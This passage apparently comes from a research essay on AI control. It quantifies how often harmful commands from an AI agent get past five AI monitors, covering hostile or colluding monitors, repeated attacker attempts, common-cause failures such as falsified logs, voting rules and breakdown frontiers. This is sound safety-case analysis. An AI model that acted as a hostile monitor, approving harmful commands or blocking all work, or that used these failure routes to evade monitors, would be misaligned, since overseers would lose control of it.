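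These figures are for one attempt. Suppose instead that an attacker makes many, that the hostile monitors stay the same throughout, and that sound monitors make fresh, independent mistakes each time. The chance that at least one harmful command passes is:

| Attempts | Independent hostility | All hostile or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.56% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.2% | 5.9% |
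| 10,000 | 22% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 72% | 65% |

All-or-none hostility is the riskier assumption only up to about 1,800 attempts. It gives a 5% chance that all five monitors are hostile, in which case the first command passes and further attempts add no risk. If the monitors are sound, 10,000 attempts have a 9.5% chance of producing a command that fools all five. The total risk after 10,000 attempts is 5% + 95% × 9.5%, or 14%.

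With independent hostility, there is almost no chance that all five monitors are hostile, but a 23% chance that at least one is. A single hostile monitor can't approve a command alone. It does raise the pass rate to one in 10,000, and an attacker with 10,000 attempts will probably succeed at that rate:

| Hostile monitors | Chance of this number | Chance that a command passes in 10,000 attempts | Contribution to the total |
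|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 9.5% | 7.36% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 63% | 12.87% |
| 2 or more | 2.3% | Almost 100% | 2.26% |

This reflects a general result in reliability theory, given in Huseby and Dahl's lecture notes from the University of Oslo. When components tend to work or fail together, assuming they are independent understates the reliability of a system that needs all of them and overstates the reliability of a system that needs only one. Blocking a single harmful command takes only one monitor that is sound and not fooled. Over thousands of attempts, however, one hostile monitor is enough to make it likely that one succeeds, so the company comes closer to needing all five monitors to be sound.

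Software assessors meet the same effect when they predict a long period without failures. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) separates the probability that a program has no faults from the probability that a faulty program survives *n* demands. As *n* grows, the second probability shrinks and the first stays the same. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that, after a clean record, conservative confidence that the software will run for a very long time without failing falls to the lowest plausible probability that it has no faults. For the monitors, the corresponding probability is the chance that none is hostile, which is 95% if they share the same goals and 77% if they don't. The parallel isn't exact, because even five sound monitors will eventually all err on the same command.

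The reversal applies only to the chance of at least one success, not to the expected number of successes. In 10,000 attempts, an average of 0.64 harmful commands pass if hostility is independent and about 500 if it is all-or-none. The chance of at least one success matters more if one command could leak the company's most valuable secret, while the expected number matters more if each command steals a small sum.

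It also matters whether anyone reacts to blocked commands. If one monitor is hostile, the attacker can expect roughly 10,000 blocked attempts before one succeeds, and each is a warning. If all five are hostile, the first command passes without a warning. A company that investigates blocked commands should stop most attackers long before the 1,800th attempt, so all-or-none hostility is still the greater danger for it.

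### Doubt about the assumption itself

The company may not know whether hostility is independent. If it is 99% sure that it is, and gives a 1% chance to all-or-none hostility, the risk of a single attempt is 0.99 × 0.0064% + 0.01 × 5%, or 0.056%. That is almost nine times the 0.0064% risk if hostility were certain to be independent.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then:

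P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the argument A is sound. In an example from Ord and his co-authors, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. That chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

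Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overstate a risk as understate it, but point out that when the calculated risk is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Their analysis therefore matters far more for the 0.001% risk calculated for a unanimous vote than for the 27% calculated for a majority vote with two hostile members. They also note that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt but can't remove it.

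### A common cause under majority voting

Sound monitors can also fail together. Let *c* be the probability that something shared, such as a falsified log, makes all five approve a harmful command. If it doesn't happen, they err independently as before, so a majority vote passes a harmful command with probability:

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.0086

For the majority vote, the two parts of this sum are equal when *c* is about 0.85%. Above that, most harmful commands that pass do so because of the common cause. For a unanimous vote, the two parts are equal when *c* is only 0.001%.

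| Chance of a common failure (*c*) | Majority vote | Any objection blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.96% | 0.10% |
| 0.85% | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Requiring unanimity makes the system over 800 times safer when there is no common cause, but only twice as safe when *c* is 0.85%. Nuclear engineers would express that value of *c* as a beta factor of just 8%.

A common cause of this size would be hard to notice by testing the monitors separately, because it would raise each monitor's miss rate only from 10% to 10.8%. In 1,000 test commands, that is about 108 misses instead of 100, a difference within ordinary chance variation. If the monitors were tested together, all five would miss the same command eight or nine times in 1,000, compared with the 0.01 times expected if their failures were independent.

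Without joint tests, the company could borrow the British nuclear regulator's cap on reliability claims. The lowest failure rate that cap allows, one in 100,000 demands, is exactly what multiplication gives for five unanimous monitors. But ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) treats that rate as the best anyone could support for a simple system, and suggests one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 for complex or novel ones. Language models are both complex and novel, so one in 1,000 seems a more suitable cap, which would make the claimed risk 100 times higher. With *c* at 0.1%, adding a sixth monitor would lower the unanimous vote's risk by less than 1%.

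Against an attacker who knows which commands trigger the common cause, *c* is effectively 1.

### What unanimity costs

Suppose each monitor also rejects 5% of good commands, independently. A good command gets past all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so requiring unanimity blocks 23% of good commands. The company could also choose to require four approvals:

| Approvals required | Harmful commands passed, none hostile | One hostile | Two hostile | Good commands blocked |
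|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.2% | 27% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 0.37% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 23% |

Requiring four approvals seems a good compromise when no monitor is hostile. It makes harmful commands about 19 times less likely to pass than a majority vote does, and it blocks only one good command in 44. But two hostile monitors that reject everything can block all work under this rule, and one can do so if approval must be unanimous.

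Nuclear plants have a similar problem. ONR warns that adding pressure-relief valves also adds to the risk that one opens when it shouldn't.

Dependence between monitors can reduce the number of good commands that unanimity blocks. If all five monitors reject the same 5% of good commands, unanimity blocks only that 5%. A company that tests five copies of one model may therefore find that unanimity blocks few good commands and count this in its favour, even though the low rate is partly a sign that the copies make the same mistakes.

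People could review the blocked commands instead of discarding them. If the agent issues 10,000 good commands a day, they would have to review about 2,260 of them under a unanimity rule. The company would then also need to measure how often tired reviewers approve harmful commands.

### Reporting where the conclusion fails

Economists have a way to report results that depend on doubtful assumptions. In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2017) start with a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that still support it. They apply this to a study of how being a child soldier affects later wages, relaxing two assumptions at once. The breakdown frontier is the boundary between the combinations of assumptions that support the conclusion and those that don't. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) uses the same idea for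 studies that compare groups before and after a policy change.

The company could begin with the claim that no more than 1% of harmful commands pass, and calculate the highest value of *c* that the claim can survive:

| Hostile monitors | Three approvals required | Four required | Five required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 0.95% | 1.0% |
| 1 | Claim fails | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| 2 | Claim fails | Claim fails | 0.90% |
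| 3 | Claim fails | Claim fails | 0% |
| 4 | Claim fails | Claim fails | Claim fails |

The majority vote meets the 1% target under the stated assumptions, but misses it if one monitor is hostile, if the common-cause failure probability *c* is 0.15%, or if each monitor's error rate is 10.6% instead of 10%. A test of 1,000 commands can't reliably distinguish those two error rates. If the company claims 0.1% instead, the four-approval rule fails with one hostile monitor, and with none it meets the claim only if *c* is no more than about 0.05%.

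Beyond the frontier, a safety case's argument no longer supports its claim, but this doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. Masten and Poirier label that region "inconclusive".

A report on the four-approval rule could then set each point of failure beside the evidence needed to rule it out:

| Assumption | Value assumed | The 1% claim fails above or at | Evidence that would rule this out |
|---|---|---|---|
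| Number of hostile monitors | 0 | 2 | Reasons to trust at least four of the five |
| Chance of a common failure | 0 | 0.95%, or 0.63% with one hostile monitor | 315 or 475 joint tests without one |
| Each monitor's error rate | 10% | 22%, or 14% with one hostile monitor | 1,000 tests with about 100 misses |

The numbers of joint tests come from the 3/*N* rule and give 95% confidence for commands like those tested. The testers should count every command that at least four of the five monitors wrongly approve. If they counted only unanimous errors, a hostile monitor that voted correctly during tests would keep the count at zero, however often the other four failed together.

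Real test results may leave less margin than they appear to. In Yang's experiment, two of 560 harmful actions (0.36%) got past the rule layer and all four judges. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, so even this result wouldn't establish the 1% claim at 95% confidence.

Some researchers summarise dependence as an effective number of independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another were worth about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives 3.5 for a panel of ten. These figures show that a panel is weaker than its size suggests, but they can't replace the joint failure rate. Kohli's judges were each wrong about 32% of the time, so 2.2 independent judges would all be wrong on 8% or 9% of questions, whereas all nine models were wrong on 5.1%.

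The report should also state how confident the company is in each row, because the doubts add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case arguing that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, which they expected to be very hard to achieve. For the three rows above, 95% confidence in each guarantees only 85% overall. Reaching 95% overall would take about 98.3% in each, which raises the number of joint tests from 475 to about 650.

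A claim about the chance that one harmful command passes should also include the number of attempts an attacker can make. If 1% of harmful commands pass, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The number of hostile monitors is the hardest assumption to support. If the five monitors are copies of one model, then realistically either none or all of them are hostile, so the company can't defend its number by arguing that two hostile monitors are less likely than one. It needs evidence that the model itself isn't hostile.
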